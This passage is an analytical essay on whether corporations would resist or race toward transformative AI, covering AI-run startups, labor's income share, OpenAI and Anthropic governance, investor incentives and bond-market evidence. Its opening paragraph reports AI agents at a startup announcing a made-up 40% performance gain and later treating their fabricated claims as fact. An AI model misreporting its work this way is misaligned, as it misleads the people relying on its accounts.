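Other experiments have gone worse. The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a startup, HurumoAI, almost entirely with AI agents. It had made no money by May, according to *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). One agent announced a 40% improvement in the performance of the company's app when nobody had done any development. The agents stored such made-up claims in memory and later treated them as facts. When Ratliff joked about a company retreat, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it.

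Automation doesn't have to follow Alexander's order, because management may be easier to automate than manual work. Mint's *AI isn't just another tech revolution* describes a café run by the startup Andon Labs, where an AI agent called Mona supervises stock, hiring and schedules while human baristas make the coffee.

Companies with one or two people have had more commercial success. Medvi, an American telehealth company, reportedly made $401 million in sales in its first year with a staff of two. But PYMNTS's *Honey, I Shrunk the Unicorn* notes that Medvi outsourced its doctors, prescriptions, shipping and legal compliance, so the headcount leaves out many of the people who did the work.

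AI suppliers also get some of what these companies save on wages. Ben Broca single-handedly runs Polsia, which sells automated tools to small businesses, and expects revenue of about $10 million in 2026. According to CzechCrunch's *Nová éra podnikání*, Broca lost money on many customers for a long time and eventually switched to free Chinese models.

The number of one-person companies earning over $1 million doubled in two years, according to an analysis by the payments company Stripe, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Why Hire Employees?* Most solo founders aren't doing that well, and competitors can easily copy products that are cheap to build. Stripe's *Solo founding is at an all-time high* finds that among startups with one founder, the median company's revenue in its first six months fell by 23% in 2025, while revenue at the top tenth rose by 19%.

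### Labor's share of income

If companies were replacing people on a large scale, workers' share of national income should fall. In the third quarter of 2026, American employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total earned from producing the country's output. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers get less than half.

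Much of the decline happened before AI could have caused it. The share fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). It fell another 1.8 percentage points in the following year, more than a quarter of the total drop over the previous 45 years. But profits swing from year to year, and statisticians often revise these figures.

Company owners receive only part of the other half, which also includes the rent that homeowners would receive if they let out their homes. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, gives this as one reason not to panic. Between early 2015 and early 2026, rental income rose by 92% and wages by 68%. The figure for employees' pay also leaves out what self-employed people earn, so someone who quits a salaried job to work for themselves can lower labor's measured share while doing the same work for the same money.

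A narrower measure avoids the housing problem by counting only income earned in corporations. Workers' share of that income fell from 79.1% in 1979 to 77.8% at the start of 2020 and 71.3% in early 2026, according to Economic Policy Institute figures in CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* (2026). Most of the fall came after the start of 2020.

The cause of workers' low share of corporate income is still disputed. Scheid (2026) attributes it partly to companies' adoption of AI, while economists who spoke to CBS News blamed older trends, such as weaker unions and tax changes. Neither explanation fits the timing well. Few companies used generative AI before 2023, so it can't explain the start of the recent drop, and unions had been shrinking for decades while workers' share barely moved.

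## Whether a company has goals of its own

An automated company would pursue whatever goal its owners or programmers gave it. In *Will Corporations Prevent the Singularity?*, Goertzel assumed that companies full of people already behave in much the same way, and the claim that corporations will prevent a singularity depends on that assumption. If a company's aims are only those of the people who run it, those aims can change as easily as people do, and nobody can predict from its legal form what it will do before a singularity.

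### The case for a corporate mind

About five weeks after Goertzel's post, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers made the argument in more detail in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). He thought the risks of a singularity were very small, but argued that corporations are already artificial agents at work in society. AI textbooks define an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. A company does both, and it can plan how to reach its goals. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in its employees' heads. It reasons by having one person propose something and others check the proposal against the company's goals before anyone acts.

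Kuipers's main evidence that a large company is distinct from the people in it is that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent. Office politics produced the decision, but Kuipers sees such politics as the way a company makes decisions, and compares it to nerve cells exciting and inhibiting one another until one signal wins. The writer Tim Maly put a similar idea into the title of an essay, *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*.

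Kuipers's version of the corporate mind would be worse than Goertzel's at preventing a singularity, because Kuipers thinks companies can't imagine something that doesn't exist yet. Apple relied on Jobs to do that. An economy without money doesn't exist yet, so individuals would have to foresee it, and the company would act on their warning only if they had enough influence inside it.

Kuipers also suggests a different goal, which is to accumulate and protect wealth. Companies can run out of money or be taken over, so the survivors tend to be good at both. He remarks in a footnote that raising shareholder value really means raising the company's assets and power. If too many shareholders cashed out, the company might not survive, so it has to persuade them to leave their money in.

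A company devoted to its shareholders and a company bent on survival would normally behave alike, but before a singularity they might not. A company devoted to its shareholders could sell everything it owned and pay out the proceeds while money still bought things. One bent on survival would never do that, and would look for a place in whatever came next. Goertzel sometimes seems to have had the second kind in mind. He thought companies might prefer merging with an AI Nanny to the uncertainty of a singularity, because they would continue to exist as part of its bureaucracy.

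### Who is in command

Two of the readers mentioned earlier rejected the idea of a corporate mind. Peter A thought the dominant shareholders were in control, and Vance Woodward thought a corporation was only a legal device, though Woodward allowed that groups in general may have something like a mind.

Peter A and Kuipers could each be right about different companies. Knowing who can overrule whom helps determine whether a company has goals of its own. Jobs didn't control a majority of Apple's votes, so the board could remove him. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes and could replace directors who tried to fire him, so Meta's goals are largely his, regardless of the company's size.

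### What the law asks of directors

The law might still give companies the fixed goal that Goertzel described. The best-known case is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919). Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends because he wanted to expand, cut the price of his cars and employ more people, and two shareholders, the Dodge brothers, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a company exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose the means but not change the end. It ordered Ford to pay a large dividend but let him go ahead with the expansion, because that was a business decision.

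A Delaware court took a similar view in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The founders of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, had tried to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from ever gaining control, saying that they were protecting the company's culture. The court replied that because they had chosen a for-profit form, they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders.

Directors seldom lose such cases because, under the *business judgment rule*, courts presume that a board is acting in the company's best interests unless a challenger proves otherwise. Kuipers reads the cases as allowing directors to consider employees, customers or the environment if they can justify this by long-term value to shareholders. For example, a company that owns farmland could spend heavily on fighting climate change.

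A board could therefore justify slowing AI down with Goertzel's argument that a singularity would destroy its shareholders' wealth, or justify racing by saying that a slower company would lose its customers. Judges would probably defer to either decision. The law makes it risky for directors to say openly that they are disregarding shareholders, but it doesn't specify how they should respond to a singularity.

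The law demands most of a board when its company is for sale. In its 1986 *Revlon* decision, the Delaware Supreme Court held that once a sale is inevitable, the board must get the highest price it can. According to Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum.

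A *public benefit corporation* is a company whose directors are legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose stated in its charter. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over that balance, so the public can't enforce it. A listed company can change its legal goal by adopting this form. Veeva Systems, a software developer, went public as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and became a public benefit corporation in 2021.

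### What OpenAI told its investors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a company in 2019 to raise money. In announcing the company, OpenAI (2019) limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, with the rest going to the nonprofit. Someone who had invested $10 million could make at most $1 billion, however rich the company became. Investors and employees signed agreements that the mission came first, even if they lost their entire stake. OpenAI also said it would be willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, to avoid a race, even if its investors then got nothing.

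The paperwork began with a large purple box of warnings. A later version advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. It also said the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to.

OpenAI had therefore considered the outcome that Goertzel thought would turn companies against a singularity. It warned its investors and kept building, and they invested anyway. This is some of the best evidence against the prevention claim, but it isn't decisive. OpenAI said only that money's future was uncertain, whereas Goertzel expected companies to resist once they thought the end of money was likely. OpenAI was also controlled by a nonprofit, so it was not the kind of public company he had in mind.

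### The clause that ended with AGI

The terms of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, also depended on whether OpenAI achieved AGI, which its charter defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once that happened, so if OpenAI succeeded in its mission, its most important partner would lose access to the results. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the companies' public statements about the partnership and describes how the terms changed.

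The charter's definition is hard to use in a contract, because two companies could argue for years about what counts as "most economically valuable work". In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a financial test instead. AGI would be reached only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, about $100 billion in total. The test protected Microsoft, which couldn't lose its rights until the technology could earn enough to pay those investors in full.

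In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. On February 27, 2026, the companies announced that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it remained the same. Under new terms announced on April 27, Microsoft's license lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, as did The Verge.

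OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns when it converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Investors now hold ordinary stock.

OpenAI probably dropped these terms because it needed a great deal of money, not because it had stopped expecting AGI. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor interviewed in Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, said that once OpenAI needed funds, nobody ever looked at its for-profit arm and judged it the best possible arrangement. Large investors don't want a claim that could expire just as the company succeeds. The April deal was a compromise for Microsoft, which gave up its exclusive license in return for rights that no longer depend on AGI.

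Goertzel predicted that corporations would favor "some kind of future in which money and shareholding still has meaning". The new contracts are consistent with that prediction. Microsoft's license runs through 2032, the year the median Metaculus forecast gives for the first general AI system, and the contracted payments will be due whether or not AGI has arrived. But Goertzel expected companies to protect shareholding by holding AI back, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their contract and kept developing the technology.

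### When directors put the mission first

OpenAI's board tested the company's written purpose on November 17, 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Altman returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressured the board, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the board was in a strong legal position because its members had no duty to increase profits. But the staff held valuable equity, and 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

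Apple in 1985 and OpenAI in 2023 suggest opposite answers to whether a company has goals of its own. Apple's board removed a founder and the company carried on, which is why Kuipers saw it as a separate agent. At OpenAI, most employees were ready to leave with the chief executive, and the company might have been reduced to a charter and very few people. If anything at OpenAI had a will of its own, it was the group of employees and investors, and that group didn't share the goal in the charter.

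*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) uses OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's to argue that people appointed to guard a company's mission can do too much as well as too little. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company's Israeli licensee. Lawsuits and boycotts followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee the right to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The paper argues that OpenAI's directors also got the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed while the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competitors.

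Fried and Reiter think that OpenAI's 2025 conversion did little to change this. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the new company, and its safety committee can block the company's decisions on safety. The directors must ignore investors on safety matters. On paper, this is the reverse of Goertzel's premise. But Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, and doesn't expect it to do anything drastic soon.

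### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is the most direct test of the premise because it became a public company on November 19, 2026. It is also a public benefit corporation with five classes of shares. The table follows Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and the close reading of the prospectus in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
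| A | Public investors and others | One per share, together 49.9% on ordinary matters | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a joint company | 50.1% on ordinary matters, from a single share | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, from a single share | None |
| E | Other employees | Only on certain special matters | None |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and a public benefit fund | Almost none | Yes |

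The founders would win a vote by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every public investor opposed them. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast their combined share, so any four can control the result, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The arrangement lasts until about three years after the number of co-founders at the company falls below three. Each founder also has roughly 240 million Class A shares, including some options, so a fall in the share price would cost them a lot, although they have promised to donate 80% of their wealth.

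Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, can remove the chief executive, Dario Amodei, only by choosing directors who might dismiss him. Its majority on the board is also less secure than it looks. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee, according to a Reuters report on KSL.

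Shareholders have always had a way to overrule the trust. The trust's designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could change its powers, as a "failsafe" against the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such power in the company's pre-listing charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them.

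Fried and Reiter call this provision a "kill switch" and consider it the best feature of the design. Trustees who know that investors can remove them are unlikely to go as far as the directors of Ben & Jerry's did. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* describes the same provision as a weakness. The two sides mostly agree about how it works but disagree about whether reckless trustees or impatient investors are the greater danger. The listing has complicated matters by giving most of the ordinary votes to neither group.

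Michael Hiltzik wrote in his Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* that it was unclear what would happen if the trustees decided the founders had lost their devotion to safety. He compared Anthropic's purpose to Google's early slogan, "Don't be evil", which he thought had proved largely wishful. Anthropic's purpose has more legal force than a slogan, but Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Boston 25 News that the real test comes only when the public benefit is costly.

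### Whether these companies fit the premise

Goertzel's premise is wrong as a description of Anthropic's legal duties. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company has warned investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities and that its decisions may conflict even with their long-term financial interests. Its goal is also no clearer than a person's. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* assesses the company's progress under five headings, including "AI's benefits are shared by everyone". Anyone can look up a share price, but Anthropic decides how to measure progress under each heading, with comments from the trust.

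Anthropic's conduct fits the premise better. In an exchange quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed things any ambitious company might do, such as signing $500 billion of computing deals and dropping a promise to pause alone if it couldn't show that its models were safe. Amodei replied with choices that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepted that these were expensive, but thought other considerations had forced several of them. Neither list settles what the company wants, because it would need money even if it cared only about its mission, and would want a good reputation even if it cared only about money. A sacrifice large enough to threaten its position would be a clearer sign, but Anthropic doesn't promise in its prospectus to slow down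 alone.

Companies that need a lot of capital seem to move toward what investors want. Kuipers's idea of survival explains this without assuming that a company has a mind. OpenAI could keep a cap on profits and a clause about AGI while it was small, but these terms became harder to keep as it needed more money. Other AI companies seem to have drawn the same lesson. According to Gioino, Fried and Reiter note that when Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI to found their own companies, neither gave outside guardians power over investors.

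But this pressure is for ordinary returns, which a company can pursue by racing as well as by resisting. If Anthropic's leaders came to expect the end of money, the company's response would depend for now on the judgment of seven people, any four of whom can outvote all the public shareholders. That is closer to Peter A's picture of a company than to Goertzel's, except that the founders' control doesn't come from owning most of the shares. The trust's designers don't seem to have counted on Anthropic's goal staying fixed by itself. They made the majority needed to change the trust grow over time, partly because they thought commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful.

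## How investors value a future without money

Goertzel assumed that a company devoted to its shareholders would resist a singularity because their shares would become worthless. In the same year, the economist James D. Miller came close to the opposite conclusion in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), arguing that if a singularity made money worthless, every other investment would become worthless too, so investors would have no financial reason to avoid the company that might cause it.

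### Miller's three outcomes

Miller supposes that a company trying to build AGI can end up in one of three ways. It may fail and lose its investors' money, or it may succeed and make them extremely rich. Third, it may build an AGI that soon destroys the value of money, by ending scarcity, creating a strange world without money, or exterminating humanity. Miller calls the third outcome a "foom", a word the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses for a sudden intelligence explosion.

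In a 2013 interview with MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, Miller compared the investor's position to a bet about an asteroid (*James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*). If a huge asteroid might hit the Earth, you should bet everything you have that it will miss, because you will either win or be dead.

Suppose a company has a 10% chance of returning five dollars for each dollar invested and a 90% chance of returning nothing. An invested dollar returns $0.50 on average (0.1 × $5), so investors turn the company down. Now suppose the company adopts a reckless research plan. Its chance of success is still 10%, but the chance of ordinary failure drops to 5%, and there is an 85% chance that money becomes worthless. Money still matters in only 15% of possible futures, and the company succeeds in two-thirds of those. Across that 15%, an invested dollar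 returns about $3.33 on average ($0.50 ÷ 0.15), compared with $1 for a dollar kept in the bank.

The reckless plan is no more likely to succeed, but it now looks like an excellent investment. Miller concluded that a company might deliberately make its software incompatible with a framework for keeping AGI friendly. In the example, a framework that turned every foom into an ordinary failure would cut the return from $3.33 back to $0.50. Miller acknowledged that a company might adopt such a framework if it also made failure less likely.

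The comparison looks different if we count a dollar as worth nothing in the futures where money is worthless:

| Value today of | Careful plan | Reckless plan |
|---|---|---|
| $1 invested in the company | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| $1 kept in the bank | $1.00 | $0.15 |

The reckless plan lowers the value of everything else without raising the company's. An investor who believed these numbers might prefer to spend the dollar today, and would invest it only if success paid more than tenfold.

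This leaves some room for Goertzel's prediction. The company that creates the danger has little reason to worry about its own share price, but shareholders in supermarkets and railways would lose 85% of their wealth. If any companies resisted a singularity to protect their shareholders, they would probably be ones that weren't building the technology.

### How much one investor matters

MIRI's interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, objected that nobody can stop an asteroid, but investors can refuse to fund a dangerous project. Miller answered with an example from Tolkien. A mine probably contains mithril, a very valuable metal, but digging might wake a Balrog, a monster that would destroy civilization. If you refuse to fund the digging, the miners will probably get the money elsewhere, perhaps from someone who doesn't believe in Balrogs. Even if you stop this company, another will dig, or a government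 will want the metal for its army. You bear the risk either way, so you might as well share the profits.

A self-interested investor's choice therefore depends on how much their own refusal would lower the chance of disaster. In the example, investing a dollar instead of banking it gains $0.35 on average, the difference between $0.50 and $0.15. Suppose the investor values the continuation of the world at 1,000 times their stake. If refusing has a probability p of preventing the project, it is worth p × 0.85 × 1,000, or 850p stakes. Refusing is then the better choice if p exceeds 0.35 ÷ 850, which is about 1 in 2,400.

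Hardly any ordinary investor has that much influence. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed, so someone who bought $1,000 of shares supplied one part in 81 million. Investors had also ordered more shares than were on sale, so somebody else would have bought those shares. Even if the investor valued their own future at $10 million, or 10,000 times the stake, refusing to buy would be worthwhile only if it had at least about a 1 in 24,000 chance of preventing the disaster.

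The same investors might want the project stopped if they could act together. Suppose 10,000 of them each have a 1 in 10,000 influence over the project. Each does better by investing, although a joint refusal would stop the project and gain each of them about 850 times their stake. In *Miller's Singularity Rising*, a 2012 review of Miller's book, Hanson describes this as an argument that preventing the destruction of the world is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Private firms supply too little of such goods.

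A controlling owner, by contrast, can stop their company's project, though rivals might carry on. If the owner values the future at 1,000 times their stake, even a 1% chance that stopping would prevent the disaster is worth 8.5 stakes, compared with a gain of 0.35 stakes from continuing. Great wealth weakens this argument somewhat, because someone with $20 billion in the company would have to value the future at $20 trillion to reach that multiple. If they value it at only 10 times their stake, stopping is worthwhile only if the chance that it prevents the disaster is above about 1 in 24.

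Anthropic's founders, who control a narrow majority of its ordinary votes, have kept building AI. On this arithmetic, they must think a disaster is much less likely than 85%, expect the change to be good, or believe that leaving the field to their rivals would put the world in more danger, but we can't tell which from their conduct alone.

### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson accepted Miller's reasoning in a commentary printed with the chapter, but called the assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". Miller had imagined one public company developing an entire AI in one go and remaking the world overnight. Hanson expected an industry of firms competing to make small parts of the product, with each innovation slightly improving what one part could do.

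Miller conceded to MIRI that the analysis "does become worthless" if an intelligence explosion is unlikely enough. He thought there was a significant chance of one that would take only days, but agreed that the history of technology favored Hanson's view.

The speed of the change matters because shareholders can collect dividends if it is slow. If money took twenty years to lose its importance, an AI company might pay out enormous profits first, and investors would value it for those. They would also have time to notice the change and organize against it. Today's industry fits Hanson's description fairly well, since several companies compete and most of them buy their chips from others. But Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing Anthropic's prospectus on thezvi, found that the business plan centers on recursive self-improvement and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If that works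 as well as Anthropic hopes, the last stage could be much faster than Hanson expected.

Hanson's other objection was that private companies were more likely than public ones to attempt ambitious AI. Private companies made 54.5% of American investment outside housing in 2007, and 83.2% of them had a controlling shareholder as manager. Such an owner would probably consider futures in which money is worthless, which stock prices would not reflect.

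Hanson was right about who would build the technology. OpenAI is still private, and Anthropic was until November 2026. But Anthropic still relied on outside investors while it was private, and had raised $141 billion by the end of June. Most of those investors were in roughly the same position as Miller's mine backers, and plenty of others were ready to replace them.

### Extinction and abundance

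Miller's foom covers both the extinction of humanity and a world so rich that nobody needs money. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, explain why these outcomes have the same effect on prices. The price of an asset depends on what it pays in each possible future, weighted by how much an extra dollar would be worth to investors there. That weight is zero in both cases, because after extinction nobody is left to want the dollar, and in a world of unlimited plenty it would buy nothing that people lacked.

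The ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date therefore depends only on the futures where money still matters. In the example, the ratio is 0.50 to 0.15 whether the 85% is all extinction, all abundance, or a mixture.

People who can influence the outcome should care a great deal about the relative odds of unlimited plenty and extinction. Suppose plenty would be as much better than today's world as extinction would be worse. If the two are equally likely, they cancel out, and a controlling owner has no reason to stop the project. If plenty is more likely, the owner should want to speed the project up, even at a loss. Miller noted in a footnote that small investors who tried to do the same would be accepting Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward justifies a bet no matter how small the chance of winning.

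This is a problem for Goertzel, who had a future of plenty in mind. Shareholders of a company that prevented that future would keep their money but lose something better. Given the choice, most would presumably tell the company to stop resisting. Goertzel's prediction therefore holds only if managers keep pursuing the share price when doing so no longer serves shareholders.

The owners have more to fear from a future in which money survives but they get less of it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models a sudden advance that raises total consumption by half but also halves the typical household's share, leaving it 25% poorer. An extra dollar would then be worth about 3.2 times as much to the household. In the model, the dividends of AI companies also grow 3.2-fold, while those of other companies grow only 1.2-fold, so AI shares insure the household against this loss. With a 1% chance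 of such an advance each year, investors would pay about twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. The risk of extinction makes the insurance less attractive, because it would never pay out if humanity died out.

Households can't buy the private stakes that founders hold, so they can insure themselves only partly. Chen's paper argues that they might therefore sensibly want to block AI even if it were more likely to help them than hurt them. This would give ordinary households, rather than corporations, a financial motive for prevention. Chen had AI agents write the paper from an outline, and warns in the preface that this result holds only if the model leaves out extinction.

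### What interest rates suggest

Interest rates might show whether investors expect the end of money, but comparing the prices of different investments can't. Interest rates reflect the choice between saving and spending, and people have little reason to save if they expect money to become worthless or expect to be much richer soon. If many people saved less, borrowers would have to offer higher interest.

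In the simplest version of this theory, the Ramsey rule, the real (after-inflation) interest rate is the sum of impatience, the yearly chance of death, and expected growth multiplied by a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value to people. With 1% impatience, a multiplier of 1 and no risk of death, 2% growth gives a real rate of 3%, and 30% growth gives 31%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this to AI in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). They argued that because long-term real rates were low, either transformative AI was probably more than 30 years away or markets were badly wrong, contrary to the efficient market hypothesis (EMH) that prices reflect what investors know. Their longer paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), tested whether higher expected growth raises long-term rates. They compared the yields of inflation-linked bonds in the United States,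 Britain, Australia and Canada with later growth, and used professional forecasts of inflation to estimate real rates in 89 countries. Rates were higher where people expected faster growth. However, none of these economies came near 30% growth, so the paper has to extend the pattern far beyond the data.

By March 2026 the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was about 2.75%, according to Basil Halperin in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). That was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. Halperin thought the rate would be far higher if investors believed what people in San Francisco believe about AI.

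If that rate would be 2% without any fear of money becoming worthless, the extra 0.75 points a year correspond roughly to a 20% chance of that happening within 30 years. If investors thought the chance was 85%, as in Miller's reckless company, the rate would be nearly 9%. Other things also move interest rates, and Halperin attributes the rise since the pandemic mostly to central banks fighting inflation. Investors may therefore put the chance close to zero, but bond prices don't rule out a modest worry.

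### Bond yields and new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi studied how yields on American government bonds moved when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released new models, using 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if each release made investors expect a faster transformation.

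To check that the declines weren't due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked random dates in the same years 5,000 times and measured the changes around them. The declines within three weeks of a release were larger than chance would plausibly produce, even after a correction for testing many kinds of bonds. Over six weeks the pooled result was weaker. The declines were concentrated in the 17 releases where forecasters on Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier rather than later, so the bond changes seem to have been a response to faster progress.

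If we take the Ramsey logic literally, each release cut investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited plenty by about 0.1 percentage points, or nearly 3 points over all 30 releases. Investors would then have seen at least a 3% yearly chance when ChatGPT appeared and grown calmer with each better model, which is very hard to believe. Lower expected growth could also explain the fall in yields, but good news about AI seems an odd reason to expect less growth. Andrews and Farboodi also find these magnitudes surprising and consider other explanations.

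Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca. If AI makes the owners of risky assets rich while other people's wages suffer, the others may save more in safe bonds. In the model, the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) presents an earlier model in which households compete for wealth before AI arrives, because their wealth will determine how much AI labor they control. In that model, rates rise to between 10% and 16%. Whether rates rise or fall evidently depends on who is saving and why.

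The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests, more simply, that faster growth would help the American government pay its debts and so make its bonds safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American default. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also complicates this explanation, finding that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

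Share prices were even less informative. The S&P 500 and Nvidia moved around model releases much as they did around random dates. Chow and colleagues had warned that share prices would be hard to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless while faster growth could raise or lower their prices.

### How investors priced the 2026 listings

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the leading AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). That week Peck asked an analyst at the rating agency S&P whether the AI apocalypse mattered to his work, and he answered "No" (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might even help AI companies, since businesses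 and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves.

The investors Peck interviewed did worry about other things. Some feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute everyone else's. Mark Malek of the brokerage Siebert was more concerned about something like the faulty update that wiped out much of the security company CrowdStrike's market value. As Miller would predict, all these losses would occur while money still had value.

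Anthropic then warned of the larger risk in its prospectus, citing "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June at $1.77 trillion. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 19, and the price closed 17% higher that day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity* (2026). The article adds that "Nobody can buy out of the downside", which is Miller's point about the mine.

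The shares soon fell 8.5% in one day. Business Standard's *Anthropic stock slides 8.5%, but is its AI risk warning the reason?* describes the warning as a free way for the company to attract attention. Investors had known about the warning for weeks, so it is unlikely to have caused a sudden fall.

We can't infer much about doom from Anthropic's debt either. Mowshowitz reported that its junior bonds yielded about 8.5%, and observed that if AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically". By the rule about price ratios, the same is true of an Anthropic bond and a government bond that matures on the same day. The extra yield on Anthropic's debt reflects the chance that the company goes bankrupt while courts and creditors still exist.

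Buyers could have ignored the warning because they disbelieved it or because, like Miller's investors, they believed it and saw no point in staying out. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Wall Street Is Wrong About Anthropic* argues that the buyers must be incoherent, because Anthropic's staff expect either catastrophe or an age in which money hardly matters, and the shares would be worthless in both. But buying is coherent if the shares would pay enough in a less likely future in between to beat spending the money now. The investor Paul Kedrosky suggested to Channel 4 News, in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that many buyers were nervous and bought anyway, as if boarding "the last plane out of Saigon".

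Bond yields suggest that most investors don't expect a future without money. Investors who expected one but saw no point in avoiding Anthropic would still have a reason to save less, and long-term rates show little sign that people are doing so. Many people also own AI shares, for example through index funds, without having considered the question. CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026) estimates that about 44% of an S&P 500 index fund depends on how well AI does.

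Miller described one way investors might slow a singularity without meaning to. As Hanson summarizes it, AI development could slow just before an expected explosion if investors thought that people who hadn't invested would gain or lose just as much. No company would have to resist, because investors would stop funding the work. So far, investment is growing. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and that forecasters expected roughly twice as much in 2026. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match this spending, so they are counting on many more years in which customers pay with money.

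## Why companies block some inventions and race for others

Investors have been willing to fund AI, but a company with plenty of money may still choose not to pursue an invention. Companies have done this before, and economists can explain fairly precisely when it is profitable.

### When old profits get in the way

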